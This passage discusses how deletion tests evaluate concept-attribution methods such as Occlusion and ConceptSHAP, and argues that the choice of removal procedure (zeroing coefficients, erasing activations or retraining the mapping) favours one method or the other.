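Deletion tests favor Occlusion at the first step. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026), a paper on video classification, defines a concept's importance as the fall in the correct label's probability when the concept's coefficient is set to zero throughout the video. If a deletion test also uses zeros and measures the same probability, no other ranking can do better after the first removal, because Occlusion has already measured the effect of removing each concept alone. Its advantage is less certain at later steps, as the example of the eyes and the mouth shows, and the paper warns that masking one concept at a time doesn't separate interactions.

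This advantage isn't a flaw if someone wants to know what will happen when they remove concepts in that way. But a good result is weak evidence about other kinds of importance, such as the effect of adding a concept that is absent from the image.

The CRAFT, 2023 and FaCT comparisons did not include ConceptSHAP, and the only test Kumar and Ahuja's overview lists for it is ConceptSHAP's own completeness measure. In the film-review experiment, the phrases with the largest effect did not belong to the concept with the highest ConceptSHAP, which suggests that it might not do well in such a comparison.

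The result would depend on how the researcher removes the concepts. In the collection where a logo and a border always appear together, the network uses only the logo, but ConceptSHAP gives each concept 0.5, so either could be removed first. If the researcher erases concepts from the network's activations, erasing the border first leaves the output unchanged, while erasing the logo first brings it to zero. If the researcher instead retrains the mapping r after each removal, either concept is enough to recover every label, so both orders give the same curve and the tie is correct. With retraining, the test measures completeness again, which would favour ConceptSHAP for the same reason that zeroing coefficients favours Occlusion.
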